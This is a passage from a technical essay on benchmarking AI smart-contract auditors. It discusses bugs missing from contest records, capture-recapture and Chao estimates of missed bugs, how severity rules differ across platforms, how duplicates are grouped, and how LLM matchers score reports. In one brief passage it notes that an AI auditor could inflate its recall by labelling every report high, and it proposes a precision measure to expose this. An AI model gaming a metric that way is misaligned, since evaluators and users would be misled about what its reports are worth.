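It is doubtful that V12 removed this many serious bugs from real contests. The Olas contest, which ran under the V12 rule from 22 January to 9 February 2026, is a useful check. Code4rena (2026) published 11 high-severity and 12 medium-severity findings from it, so V12 had left plenty for people to find. *Pipeline vs Zellic V12* (2026), an anonymous write-up, goes through V12's list for one of the three parts of the code. The list has one medium-severity issue and ten low-level ones. They include a setup function that anybody could call first to become the contract's owner, and a displayed reward that is too low by a tiny rounding error.

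If the other two parts of Olas were similar, V12 excluded at most a few medium-severity bugs, compared with 23 published findings. This would barely affect a benchmark restricted to high-severity bugs, but one that includes low-severity findings would lose far more. The evidence is limited, because it covers one part of one contest and comes from an author who had a competing tool to compare.

An evaluator cannot simply add the excluded bugs back, because no judge ruled on them and some of V12's reports may be wrong. According to one of its Olas entries, two services with very large identification numbers would share a counter, so an action on one could cancel signatures for the other. The two language models in the anonymous author's own tool classified the same code as safe because the project limits these numbers to a smaller size elsewhere. A judge would have settled the disagreement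 in an ordinary contest, but the V12 rule made any submission about it out of scope, whether or not the bug was real.

It is better to score these bugs separately. Code4rena stored V12's findings in the contest repository, so evaluators can first compare an AI auditor's reports with that file. A report that matches an entry earns no credit and no penalty, and evaluators compute recall and precision from the remaining reports. The AI auditor must not have access to the file during such a test. Alternatively, evaluators can give the auditor both the file and the list of known issues, as the platform did for the human participants, and tell it to look for other bugs.

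The exclusions also make contests from different years hard to compare. EVMbench's contests cover the bot-race period and the start of the V12 period. ScaBench and the Zellic set end before V12's launch, so their lists still contain easy bugs that later Code4rena lists may lack. This matters especially when evaluators compare old contests with recent ones to check whether a model has memorised the old reports. A model could score lower on the recent contests because it memorised the old reports, or because V12 may have removed easy bugs from the recent lists.

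### Bugs that the original reviewers missed

Contest results can omit a bug that somebody reported. When Zellic entered V12 in six live contests on other platforms, judges rejected three of its submissions for formatting mistakes. Zellic says all three would otherwise have been high severity. If no other participant reported those bugs, they are missing from the published results.

Bugs that nobody reported are harder to study, since finding them requires another search of the same code. In 2026, the security firm Dedaub took eight of its own completed audits, put the reports aside and had a range of AI auditors review the code from scratch (Mansouri, *AI Smart Contract Audit*, 27 November). These were private audits, with two to four people working for 4 to 30 days, but the same reasoning applies to contests.

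Six of the projects were in Solidity, one was in the language Move and one was for the TON blockchain. They ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000. Dedaub's auditors had reported 61 bugs of medium severity or above in them.

The simplest kind of AI auditor was a leading model with one short prompt. Others added checklists or had a model sort the output of conventional security scanners. The most elaborate were Dedaub's own pipelines, which mapped the project, searched for bugs in parallel and tried to prove each one before reporting it. None of the AI auditors saw the original human reports. An AI matcher compared their findings with those reports. Dedaub also triaged each AI auditor's ten most severe findings on each project, and people reviewed all of those rated medium or higher.

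Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again with newer models about four months later. On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 serious bugs, the results were:

| | June 2026 | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI auditor | 23% | 45% |
| Best specialised AI auditor | 40% | 60% |
| All AI auditors together | 59% | 73% |

In the second run, a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra did better than the full pipelines did in June. The heaviest pipeline still scored highest, but it cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. Dedaub reran that pipeline on only four of the Solidity projects, so its lead is less certain than it looks in the table.

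Across all eight projects, the AI auditors together found 32 of the 61 serious bugs, or 52%. The Move project lowered the figure because it had 28 of the bugs and the auditors found only 9 of them, up from 3 in June. The auditors found 17 of the 22 critical and high bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri writes that the medium bugs the auditors missed tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification.

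They also found 16 serious bugs, two high severity and fourteen medium, that were not in Dedaub's reports. On average, an AI auditor's ten most severe findings on a project included 4.5 known bugs and about 1.1 real serious bugs that the human auditors had missed. An evaluator who scored these results only against the original reports would have counted every new bug as a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with EVMbench, where it has no reliable way to tell whether an additional report is a real bug or a mistake. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that even a benchmark with every finding from a contest would mislabel such reports.

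In this study, one bug changes the result by more than one and a half percentage points, and Dedaub ran each AI auditor only once per round. Dedaub's own staff decided which new bugs were real, with no outside judge. The audits also predate the firm's use of AI. Auditors and contest participants who use AI have probably already found some of the bugs that an AI auditor would otherwise add.

### Estimating what both sides missed

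Together, the human and AI auditors found 61 + 16 = 77 serious bugs. There are probably others that both missed. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many.

A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake catches 100, marks them and releases them. A week later the biologist catches another 100 and finds marks on 20. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 20% of all the fish have marks. Since 100 fish have marks, the lake holds about 500.

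In Dedaub's study, the human audit is the first catch and the AI search is the second:

- the human auditors found 61 serious bugs
- the AI auditors found 32 + 16 = 48
- both found 32

The AI auditors found 32 of the 61 bugs that the humans had found, or 52%. If they were equally good at finding the bugs that the humans had missed, their 48 bugs are 52% of the total. The estimated total is then

61 × 48 / 32 = 91.5,

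or about 92 serious bugs. On this estimate the human reports contained two thirds of the serious bugs, and about 15 bugs escaped both searches. Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. The standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 79 to 103, even if every assumption of the method holds.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that the AI search is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the human auditors found it. This is unlikely to be true, because some bugs are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the code has 100 bugs, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. The human auditors and the AI auditors each find 80% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones, so each side finds 50. They share 32 obvious bugs and 2 subtle ones. The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 bugs instead of 100. The estimate is too low because the two sides tend to find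 and miss the same bugs, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if the searches were independent.

Dedaub's numbers show signs of this. Both sides did worse on medium bugs than on high or critical ones, and applying the formula to each severity separately gives a higher total.

| Severity | Human auditors found | AI auditors found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
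| High | 14 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| Medium | 39 | 29 | 15 | 75 |

These add up to about 100 bugs instead of 92, so the human reports would have contained about 61% of them. The gap is almost entirely in medium bugs, of which the human auditors found only about half. The reports appear nearly complete for critical and high bugs, but those estimates rest on very few cases. Bugs of the same severity also differ in how hard they are to find, so 100 may still be too low.

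The formula can instead give too high a total if people and AI auditors have opposite strengths, because their findings would then overlap little. For example, people might be good at business logic and AI auditors at mechanical mistakes. The pattern across severities is evidence against this in Dedaub's case, but it may be true for some kinds of bug.

Dedaub's reviewers examined only the ten most severe findings of each AI auditor on each project, so the 16 new bugs exclude any further down the list. The matcher, however, seems to have compared all the findings with the human reports. If the unchecked findings contained another eight real serious bugs, the AI auditors' total would be 56 and the estimate would rise to 61 × 56 / 32, or about 107. Matching errors could lower the estimate. If three of the 16 new bugs were known ones described in different words, the overlap would be 35 and the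 estimate about 84.

An incomplete ground truth exaggerates recall when the AI auditors would also miss the bugs it lacks. In the figures above, the AI auditors' joint recall is 52% whether measured against the human reports (32 / 61) or the estimated total (48 / 91.5). The two match because the formula is based on the assumption that the AI auditors do equally well on known and unknown bugs. In the example with obvious and subtle bugs, however, the AI auditors find 68% of the bugs on the human list (34 of 50) but only 50% of the bugs in the code (50 of 100).

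Dedaub's two-thirds figure should not be applied directly to public contests. A contest brings in far more people than a private audit, which should make its list of bugs more complete. But the Consensys Diligence analysis suggests that the number of participants is a poor guide to how thoroughly they searched. A comparable study would have to run AI auditors on past contest code and have independent judges rule on everything the auditors report.

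### Using duplicates to estimate the gap

Contest records also provide an estimate of missed bugs without a new search, because they show how many participants reported each finding. If almost every finding has many reporters, the participants have probably found nearly everything they could. If many findings have only one reporter, there are probably others that nobody happened to find.

The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula for counting species. Applied to a contest, it needs only the number of findings with exactly one reporter (f1) and with exactly two (f2):

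estimated total = findings on the list + f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose a contest ends with 10 findings. Four were each reported by only one participant, two by exactly two participants, and the other four by three or more. The estimated total is 10 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 14, so about four bugs are missing. An AI auditor that matched five of the ten findings and found none of the missing bugs would have a measured recall of 50% and a true recall of about 36%.

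The formula follows from a simple model of chance. Assume that participants report bugs independently and that each bug attracts λ reports on average. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probabilities of zero, one and two reports are

- P0 = e^(−λ)
- P1 = λ × e^(−λ)
- P2 = λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Dividing P1² by 2 × P2 gives e^(−λ), which is P0, so the numbers of findings with one and two reporters are enough to estimate the number with none. Some bugs are always harder to find than others, so the true number with no reports is at least as large as the formula gives, apart from chance. Chao's estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

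The estimated number of bugs that nobody found depends only on the rarely reported findings, so it suits contests that exclude bugs found by machines. The bugs that a bot or V12 removes are mostly easy ones that many people would have reported. Removing them shortens the list of findings but has little effect on the estimate.

With few findings, however, the estimate is unstable. If the judge in the example decided that one pair of reports described two different bugs, the list would have 11 findings, six with a single reporter and one with two. The estimate would rise from 14 to 11 + 36 / 2 = 29. A common correction for small samples lowers the two estimates to 12 and 18.5, but that one decision about duplicates still raises the estimated number of missing bugs from 2 to 7.5. The formula is more useful for a contest with dozens of findings, or for many contests combined.

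Judges can also distort the estimate by accepting invalid reports. Such a report probably has only one author, so it raises f1 and makes the list look less complete than it is.

Widespread use of AI by the participants has the opposite effect. If fifty people run the same model on the same code, they will submit many of the same bugs. Few findings will have a single reporter, so Chao's formula will indicate that the list is almost complete, even though the fifty people have in effect done only one search.

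## How severity is graded and how it moves the detection rate

An AI auditor's detection rate depends on how severe the bugs in the test are, because AI auditors usually find a larger share of the severe ones. Contest judges grade severity, and they have considerable discretion and apply different rules on different platforms. The same bug can be high severity in one contest, medium in another and missing from the results of a third.

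### What counts as high or medium

The table compares the latest versions of Code4rena's *Severity classifications*, Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity* and CodeHawks' *How to Evaluate a Finding Severity*. CodeHawks is the contest platform of the security firm Cyfrin.

| | Code4rena | Sherlock | CodeHawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Direct theft or loss of assets, or indirect loss by a realistic route | Direct loss of funds without extensive outside conditions | High impact and high likelihood |
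| Medium | Harm to the system's function or availability, or a loss that depends on stated assumptions | A loss that needs particular conditions or is tightly limited, or a broken core function | Intermediate combinations, such as high impact and low likelihood |
| Size of loss | No percentage, but trivial amounts are low severity | High: over 1% and over $10. Medium: over 0.01% and over $10 | No threshold |
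| Trusted administrators | Reckless mistakes don't count; harm from reasonable use is at most medium | Obvious mistakes don't count; harm the administrator could not foresee can be medium | No general rule |
| Broken functions | Usually medium | Medium if funds are stuck for over a week or a time-sensitive function fails; high if both happen | Severe disruption counts as high impact |

The platforms differ most in how they treat likelihood. CodeHawks combines the harm a bug could do with the chance that somebody exploits it. Sherlock tells its judges to ignore likelihood, so they consider which conditions an attack needs but not how often those conditions arise. Code4rena's definitions include likelihood only for particular cases, such as lost fees.

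CodeHawks allows either of two severity grades for four of its nine combinations of impact and likelihood. High impact with medium likelihood, for example, can be graded high or medium. CodeHawks lists the subjectivity of the judge and the project as a third factor. Cyfrin's *Findings Severity* gives the lower grade in all four cases. An older CodeHawks page, *What is a finding?*, graded high impact with medium likelihood as high, but it reserved "high impact" for bugs that could cost more than 10% of the system's assets or seriously harm most users.

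### One bug under three sets of rules

Suppose a vault holds $2 million for 100 depositors with $20,000 each. A faulty function lets anyone take 0.5% of every balance, which is $100 per depositor and $10,000 altogether. The attack works only once.

On Code4rena this bug is high severity, because an attacker steals funds directly and $10,000 is not a trivial amount. On Sherlock it is medium, because each depositor loses less than 1%. On CodeHawks it is high, because the attack is easy and puts funds directly at risk. A benchmark of high-severity findings would therefore include the bug if the contest had run on Code4rena or CodeHawks, but not if on Sherlock.

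Small changes to the bug produce other disagreements. The grades below follow a literal reading of the rules, and a judge could decide otherwise.

| Version of the bug | Code4rena | Sherlock | CodeHawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 0.5% of deposits, once | High | Medium | High |
| Takes 0.5% of deposits, as often as the attacker likes | High | High | High |
| Takes 5% of interest that is still accruing, over $10 per depositor | Medium | High | High |
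| Takes 0.5% of deposits, but only with an unusual token that the project's documents don't mention | Out of scope | Invalid | High or medium |

No platform is consistently the strictest. Sherlock is stricter than Code4rena about the small theft but more generous about the loss of accruing interest, which Code4rena never graded above medium. The version with the unusual token could be high severity on CodeHawks and earn nothing on the other two platforms.

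The choice of blockchain can change a grade. Front-running attacks work by getting a transaction in ahead of a victim's. Sherlock grades these attacks one step lower on blockchains that hide pending transactions, so a high becomes a medium and a medium becomes invalid.

### What else moves a label

Participants have a reason to overstate severity because a higher grade usually pays more. Under the older CodeHawks rules, a high-severity finding earned five times as many shares of the prize pool as a medium one with the same number of reporters. In the example contest given with those rules, which has a $30,000 pool, the only participant to report a particular high-severity bug earns about $8,950 for it. If the judge had graded it medium, the payment would have been about $2,350.

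Code4rena used penalties to discourage inflated severity grades. Its judges rejected reports with plainly inflated grades and could reduce the scores of participants who filed low-severity bugs as medium or high. In 2023 a panel of three senior judges, which Code4rena called its Supreme Court, considered writing more detailed rules on inflated grades but left the matter to each judge. The penalties probably deterred wild claims more than attempts to argue that a borderline bug was high severity.

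The number of people who report a bug may also affect its grade. Sherlock gives all duplicates of a bug the highest severity that any of them establishes, and Code4rena similarly graded a finding by its worst demonstrated consequence. The more people report a bug, the more likely one of them is to demonstrate a worse consequence. Easy bugs get more reports, so they may be graded slightly higher than hard ones that could do the same harm. This would raise an AI auditor's recall on high-severity findings, since it is also most likely to find easy bugs.

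Sponsors influence grades both before a contest starts and in disputes afterwards. On Sherlock, they can list properties that the code must always keep, and a bug that breaks one can be medium even if it does little harm. One of Sherlock's examples is a function that an administrator can call twice, although the project's documentation allows only one call. Other contests define their own scale. *SPECA* reports that in the Fusaka contest, a high-severity bug had to affect more than 33% of the Ethereum network and a medium one more than 5%. That is quite a different standard from one that rates a theft from a single vault as high.

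Judges also disagree about how severity should be defined. Code4rena's panel had to be unanimous to change a rule, and it could not agree on severity. One judge wanted "high" to include attacks that halt a protocol, which the existing text treated as medium. Another wanted to define severity by whether a bug breaks a core property of the system. The third was broadly satisfied with the existing text.

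The rules also change. Sherlock's *Criteria Changelog* records twelve versions between August 2023 and June 2025. In January 2024, Sherlock rewrote its explanations of high and medium severity and stopped treating earlier decisions as precedents. It clarified both grades again in September 2024. The June 2025 changes dealt with trusted roles and repeated attacks that block a system. New rules apply only to contests that start after the change, so two Sherlock contests a year apart may have used different standards. ScaBench's contests ran from August 2024 to August 2025, and Sherlock revised its rules four times in that period.

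Code4rena's 2023 panel recommended including unusual tokens unless the sponsor opted out, but the latest rules exclude them unless the sponsor lists them. The last version of the vault bug might therefore have counted in an earlier contest.

Benchmarks that draw on private audits have less information about how severity was graded. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) examined 160 reports from 26 firms and found that only 26% defined their severity levels. Some firms used a numerical formula, some followed a published standard, and many relied on judgment without stating any criteria. A dataset builder can map these labels to one scale, but the same label may still stand for different amounts of harm.

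### How often graders agree

Sherlock's *Understanding Critical, High, Medium, and Low Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* calls severity classifications "ultimately subjective" and says auditors may rate the same issue differently. Nobody appears to have measured this disagreement in contests by having several judges grade the same findings independently. The closest evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for grading bugs in ordinary software. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a bug, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether a victim has to do something. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which maps to a level from "none" to "critical".

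*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each rated four of eight vulnerabilities from short descriptions. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% rated the attack as local and 40% as coming over the network. The researchers also analysed, for five vulnerabilities, whether participants thought the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, and participants split about 60 to 40 on each. Agreement on this question was close to 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Years of experience made no difference.

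Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity level, 27 to a higher level and 24 to a lower one. The participants did not generally become stricter or more lenient, so most of the changes were probably noise.

These figures likely overstate ordinary disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose types of bug and questions that experts had described as difficult. But they also cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi that used mostly random vulnerabilities, where 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the official US vulnerability database.

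*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, found much better agreement. Eight people rated threats using 11 CVSS questions and ten more about AI agents, after practising on two examples. The researchers then calculated each threat's severity level from the answers. Pairs of raters ended at the same level 92.3% of the time (95% interval 84.6% to 98.0%). That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, so it would look high if most of the threats belonged to one level. The training and the detailed questions may still have helped the raters agree.

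Contest judges have more information than the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study, who saw only short descriptions. The judges can run a proof of concept and read the arguments of the sponsor and the contestants. But a single judge often decides the severity, and many rules depend on phrases such as "extensive limitations". Evaluators could measure how much judges disagree by having two or three experienced judges grade a sample of published findings without seeing the original labels.

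### How the mix of severities changes the result

In Dedaub's test, as Mansouri reports, the AI auditors together found 17 of the 22 critical and high bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Their overall recall depends on how many of each the list contains:

- On a list of only critical and high bugs, they would score 77%.
- On the actual list, where 36% of the bugs were critical or high, they scored 52%.
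- On a list with equal numbers of medium bugs and of critical or high bugs, they would score about 58%.

The workflow's recall followed a similar pattern in the live contest that *Shuttle* describes, falling from 75% on high-severity findings to 44% on medium, 16% on low and 7% on informational ones. Yet its rank among participants hardly changed, going from joint first on high-severity findings to joint second on medium and third on low. Most human participants evidently also reported only a small part of the less serious findings. Recall on these may be low partly because they are numerous and pay little, as well as because they are hard to notice.

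An AI auditor can score lower overall than a rival it beats at every severity if the two are tested on different mixes of high and medium bugs. Suppose auditor A finds 70% of high and 30% of medium bugs, and auditor B finds 75% and 40%. A would score 62% on a set of 80 high and 20 medium bugs, while B would score 47% on a set of 20 high and 80 medium bugs.

To avoid this, evaluators should publish recall separately for each severity. For a single figure, they can then apply the same reference mix to every AI auditor:

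standardised recall = (reference share of high × recall on high) + (reference share of medium × recall on medium)

With an even mix of severities, A scores 50% and B scores 57.5%, which correctly ranks B above A. Demographers make the same kind of adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

Of the high and medium Code4rena findings in the SCAR dataset, 29% are high and 71% are medium, which is a realistic reference mix. The table applies this mix to the two real tests, with Dedaub's critical bugs counted as high because Code4rena has no critical grade.

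| | Dedaub's AI auditors together | *Shuttle* workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on high | 77% (17 of 22) | 75% (6 of 8) |
| Recall on medium | 38% (15 of 39) | 44% (28 of 64) |
| Recall on the actual mix | 52% | 47% |
| Standardised to an even mix | 58% | 59% |
| Standardised to Code4rena's mix | 50% | 53% |

Dedaub's AI auditors have the better result on the actual mix, but the *Shuttle* workflow is slightly ahead after standardisation. This doesn't make it the better system. The tests used different code, and Dedaub's figures combine many AI auditors. The difference is also too small to mean much, as the standard error of a standardised recall shows:

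standard error = √( w_H² × r_H × (1 − r_H) / n_H + w_M² × r_M × (1 − r_M) / n_M )

Here w is the reference share, r the recall and n the number of findings at each severity. With Code4rena's mix, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for both tests, so each figure has a 95% range of roughly 12 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because bugs within one project often resemble each other.

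The reference mix should normally leave out low-severity findings, because their number depends heavily on how a dataset builder splits the reports. Standardisation also requires data for every severity in the mix. EVMbench has only high-severity bugs, so its results can be compared only with other tests' recall on high-severity bugs.

Standardisation also cannot correct for judges who draw the line between high and medium in different places. Suppose an AI auditor detects 8 of a contest's 10 high findings and 8 of its 20 medium findings. A stricter judge would have graded 4 of the high findings as medium, 2 of which the auditor detected.

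| | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on high | 8 / 10 = 80% | 6 / 6 = 100% |
| Recall on medium | 8 / 20 = 40% | 10 / 24 = 42% |
| Standardised to an even mix | 60% | 71% |
| High and medium together | 16 / 30 = 53% | 16 / 30 = 53% |

Both separate rates rise although the AI auditor found the same bugs. The four borderline findings were harder for it to detect than the other high-severity findings but easier than the average medium one, so moving them to medium raises both rates. Only the combined recall stays the same, so evaluators should publish it and the severity counts alongside the standardised figure. If they doubt particular grades, they can recalculate the results with those findings moved.

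The line between medium and low matters more on Sherlock, where downgrading a bug to low removes it from the results, so a correct report of it looks like a false alarm.

### Finding a bug and grading it

An AI auditor can describe a bug correctly and still misjudge its severity. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) concludes that grading severity is considerably harder for language models than simple detection. The best model, which the researchers had trained for the task, gave the right severity in 64.58% of cases.

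Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to grade 240 bug bounty reports whose CVSS ratings had been agreed between the software's vendor and the reporter. With prompting alone, the best result was 49.6% of reports graded correctly, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too severely. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly graded more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

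Feng and colleagues explain that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high grade, but a low grade requires ruling out anything worse, which reports rarely do. Newer models may grade better, although in a small follow-up a more advanced model also inferred an account takeover that the report's author had never claimed.

Evaluators should score detection and grading separately. If an AI auditor finds a high-severity bug but calls it low, the bug should still count in full towards its recall on high-severity bugs, and the wrong label should count in a separate grading score. *Shuttle* scores detection this way, counting a report as a hit if it identifies the root cause.

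The wrong label still matters to users, who may read only the reports marked medium or higher. Suppose a contest has 10 high-severity findings, and an AI auditor describes 8 of them. It labels five high, two medium and one low. Then

- recall = 8 / 10 = 80%
- recall among reports labelled medium or higher = 7 / 10 = 70%
- correct grades among the bugs it found = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

Human auditors also underrate the severity of bugs. Qasse and colleagues describe a bug in the lending project BetterBank that an audit classified as low severity. The developers did not fully apply the auditors' fix before launch, and in 2025 an attacker used the bug to take about $5 million.

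Severity labels can also affect which findings get reviewed. Dedaub's staff reviewed only findings that the AI auditor had rated medium or higher, so they would have missed a serious new bug that it rated low.

An AI auditor could score well on recall among serious reports by labelling everything high. Evaluators should therefore also publish the share of its high-severity labels that are correct. If it marks 30 reports as high and six describe high-severity bugs, that share is 20%, and users can't rely much on its labels to decide what to read first.

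Recall among reports labelled medium or higher is often the fairer measure for comparing AI auditors with human participants. On Sherlock, a person who identifies the root cause of a high-severity bug but describes only a low-severity consequence gets no share of the reward for it, so an AI auditor that receives full credit for the same report is being held to a lower standard.

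## Duplicates, and deciding whether an AI report matches a known bug

Contest judges and matchers both decide whether two reports describe the same bug, but often by different definitions, so a report that would have earned money in a contest can count as a miss in a benchmark.

### How judges group submissions

Code4rena's *Judging criteria* defined duplicates by root cause. Two reports were duplicates if a reasonable fix for the root cause of one would also stop the attack in the other, even if the reports described different attacks or consequences. The fix had to be reasonable because a drastic one can remove unrelated bugs. For example, deleting the withdrawal function would stop every attack on withdrawals, even though those attacks could have different causes.

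Whether two reports count as duplicates can depend on which fix the judge has in mind. Suppose one report states that anyone can list a malicious token on an exchange, and another states that a malicious token can re-enter the withdrawal function. An approved list of tokens would stop both attacks, while a reentrancy lock would stop only the second. A judge who sees the missing list as the root cause would merge the reports, but one who sees two missing protections would keep them separate.

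Under Sherlock's rules, a report is a duplicate of another only if it identifies the root cause, an impact of at least medium severity and a valid path to that impact. Sherlock also allows broader groups than Code4rena. Sherlock's judges may treat the same logic mistake in several places as one root cause, even across different contracts. Sherlock gives the example of an unsafe conversion of a large integer to a smaller type. Different scenarios for the same type of reentrancy also belong together. However, judges may separate the reports if the code, impact or fixes differ.

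CodeHawks also groups reports by root cause, whatever severity the participants claimed. In its example, two reports of a missing check for the zero address count as duplicates, even though one participant reports it as a high-severity loss of funds and the other as a low-severity loss of precision.

### One missing check in three functions

Suppose a contract has three functions, `setFee`, `setOracle` and `sweep`, that only the owner should be able to call. None of them checks who the caller is. An AI auditor reports the problem in `setFee` but not in the other two.

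If all three functions call a shared helper that should have made the check, one fix to the helper corrects all three. The contest list would then contain one finding under either platform's rule, and the AI auditor would score 1/1 if the matcher accepts its description.

If each function needs its own check, fixing `setFee` leaves the other two vulnerable. On a literal reading of Code4rena's rule, these are three findings, so the same report scores 1/3. A Sherlock judge could still merge them as one access-control mistake, and a Code4rena judge could merge them by treating the three added checks as one reasonable fix. Either decision would bring the score back to 1/1.

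The choice can raise or lower a contest's overall recall. Suppose the contest has seven other findings and the AI auditor reports three of them.

| What the AI auditor reports about the missing check | Merged into one finding | Split into three findings |
|---|---|---|
| Only `setFee` | 4 / 8 = 50% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| All three functions | 4 / 8 = 50% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

Both versions of the report get the same score against the merged list, although a developer who received the first might fix only `setFee`. Evaluators can show this difference by recording each finding's affected functions and publishing how many of those functions the AI auditor named.

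### How rewards shrink as more people report a bug

The grouping also determines what each participant earns. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the number of shares for each submission in a group of n:

- high severity: 10 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n
- medium severity: 3 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n

Dividing by n splits the reward among the participants, and the power of 0.85 shrinks the total they split. The submission the judge selects for the published report earns 30% more. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* gives the same kind of formula, with 5 shares for a high, 1 for a medium and a factor of 0.9. The worked table in Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work* shows that CodeHawks uses Sherlock's numbers.

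The table gives the total shares for all participants who reported a bug, without the 30% bonus.

| Number of reports | Code4rena high | Code4rena medium | Sherlock high | Sherlock medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.50 | 2.55 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5.22 | 1.57 | 3.28 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.69 | 1.94 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

In one of Code4rena's examples, a contest has two high-severity findings. The only person to report the first receives 4,798.84 USDC, while the 19 submissions for the second share about 201 USDC.

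The platforms shrink the total to discourage people from entering under several names. A participant who alone finds a high-severity bug on Code4rena gets 10 shares with one account and 8.5 with two. But if one other person has also found the bug, a second account raises the participant's total from 4.25 shares to 4.82, or 2.41 per account. The number of reports may therefore overstate how many people found a bug.

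Code4rena probably changed the factor it uses to reduce awards for duplicate reports at some point. In the Numoen contest of January 2023, the only participant to report the high-severity bug received about 33 times as much as someone who shared a medium-severity bug with four others. That ratio matches a factor of 0.9 with the 30% bonus included, whereas a factor of 0.85 would give 41.5.

Other platforms set different penalties for duplicates. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* describes a scheme for AI agents in which a high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses one point for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. After 12 duplicates, the finding keeps 25% of its weight, compared with 14% under Code4rena's formula.

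### Weighting recall by payout

OpenAI's reward-based score for EVMbench is an example of payout-weighted recall:

payout-weighted recall = payouts for the findings that the AI auditor reports / payouts for all findings

Suppose a Code4rena contest has a high-severity bug with one report, a high-severity bug with 20 reports and a medium-severity bug with five. Their shares are 10, 0.46 and 1.57. An AI auditor that finds the second and third bugs has a recall of 67% but a payout-weighted recall of 17%. Another that finds only the first bug has a recall of 33% and a payout-weighted recall of 83%.

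Payout-weighted recall therefore rewards finding rare bugs as well as severe ones, and rarity can outweigh severity. On Code4rena, a medium-severity bug with one report is worth more than a high-severity bug with nine. On Sherlock, the high-severity bug is worth less than the medium one only once it has 17 reports.

This is useful if the evaluator wants to know what an AI auditor would add to a team of people, who will probably find the common bugs anyway. But a bug may have few reports for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as few participants opening the file or the contest attracting few experts. Wrongly accepted reports also tend to receive the largest possible weight, because they usually have a single author.

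Payouts also magnify the effect of duplicate decisions. Six participants report the missing checks in the earlier example, two for each function. If the judge merges the reports into one high-severity finding, it is worth 10 × 0.85^5 = 4.44 shares. If the judge splits them into three high-severity findings with two reports each, the findings are worth 3 × 10 × 0.85 = 25.5 shares in total, almost six times as much.

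Adding up dollars across contests is also a problem, because one contest with a $1 million pool counts as much as twenty with $50,000 pools. Evaluators can instead calculate the AI auditor's share of the rewards in each contest and average the shares. They should use the share formula, not the total paid to each participant. Code4rena's totals could include two bonuses, each worth 10% of the pool for high and medium findings, for the participants with the best overall results.

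### EVMbench's matcher

EVMbench uses GPT-5 to decide whether an AI auditor's report matches a known bug. For each known bug, GPT-5 receives the entire report and the bug's description, and returns yes or no.

According to Nethermind, an AI report matches a known bug only if it describes the same flaw in the same code path and the same fix would repair both. When GPT-5 judges a match, it can accept different terminology but must be strict about the type of vulnerability, the root cause and the location.

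The location requirement can conflict with how a judge grouped submissions. If a merged finding's description mentions only `setOracle`, GPT-5 could reject a report of the same missing check in `setFee`. The AI auditor would then score 0/1, even though the judge grouped both as one bug.

### The AuditAgent scorer

ScaBench replaced its own scorer with one that Nethermind developed for its AuditAgent product. Nethermind's *Scoring Algorithm* takes each known finding in turn and follows these steps:

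1. The program divides the AI auditor's reports into batches of ten.
2. A language model compares the finding with one batch. It answers "exact match" if a report identifies the contract, the function, the core problem and its consequences. If only the consequences are missing, it answers "partial match".
3. The program repeats the comparison and takes the majority answer. If three answers all differ, it records a partial match.
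4. After an exact match, the program removes that report from the pool and moves on to the next finding. Otherwise it tries the next batch, keeping the first partial match in reserve.
5. At the end, the program removes repeated partial matches and counts the unused reports as false positives. It exempts reports labelled as informational or best practice.

The program always needs a second vote, but according to *CLAUDE.md*, the repository's instructions for an AI coding tool, it skips the third if the first two agree. The file also describes the treatment of three-way ties as conservative. A three-way tie doesn't increase recall, because only exact matches count, but it keeps the report off the list of false positives.

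Voting removes some random errors. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three would be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. The improvement will be smaller in practice because the same model is given the same text each time and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

The two matchers can score the same reports differently:

| What the AI auditor submits | EVMbench | AuditAgent scorer |
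|---|---|---|
| The right flaw and function, without the consequences | Probably a match | Partial match, not counted in recall |
| One report that describes two known bugs | Two matches possible | One match |
| Two reports of the same known bug | One match | One match and one false positive |
| A report of the right function with the wrong cause | No match | No match |
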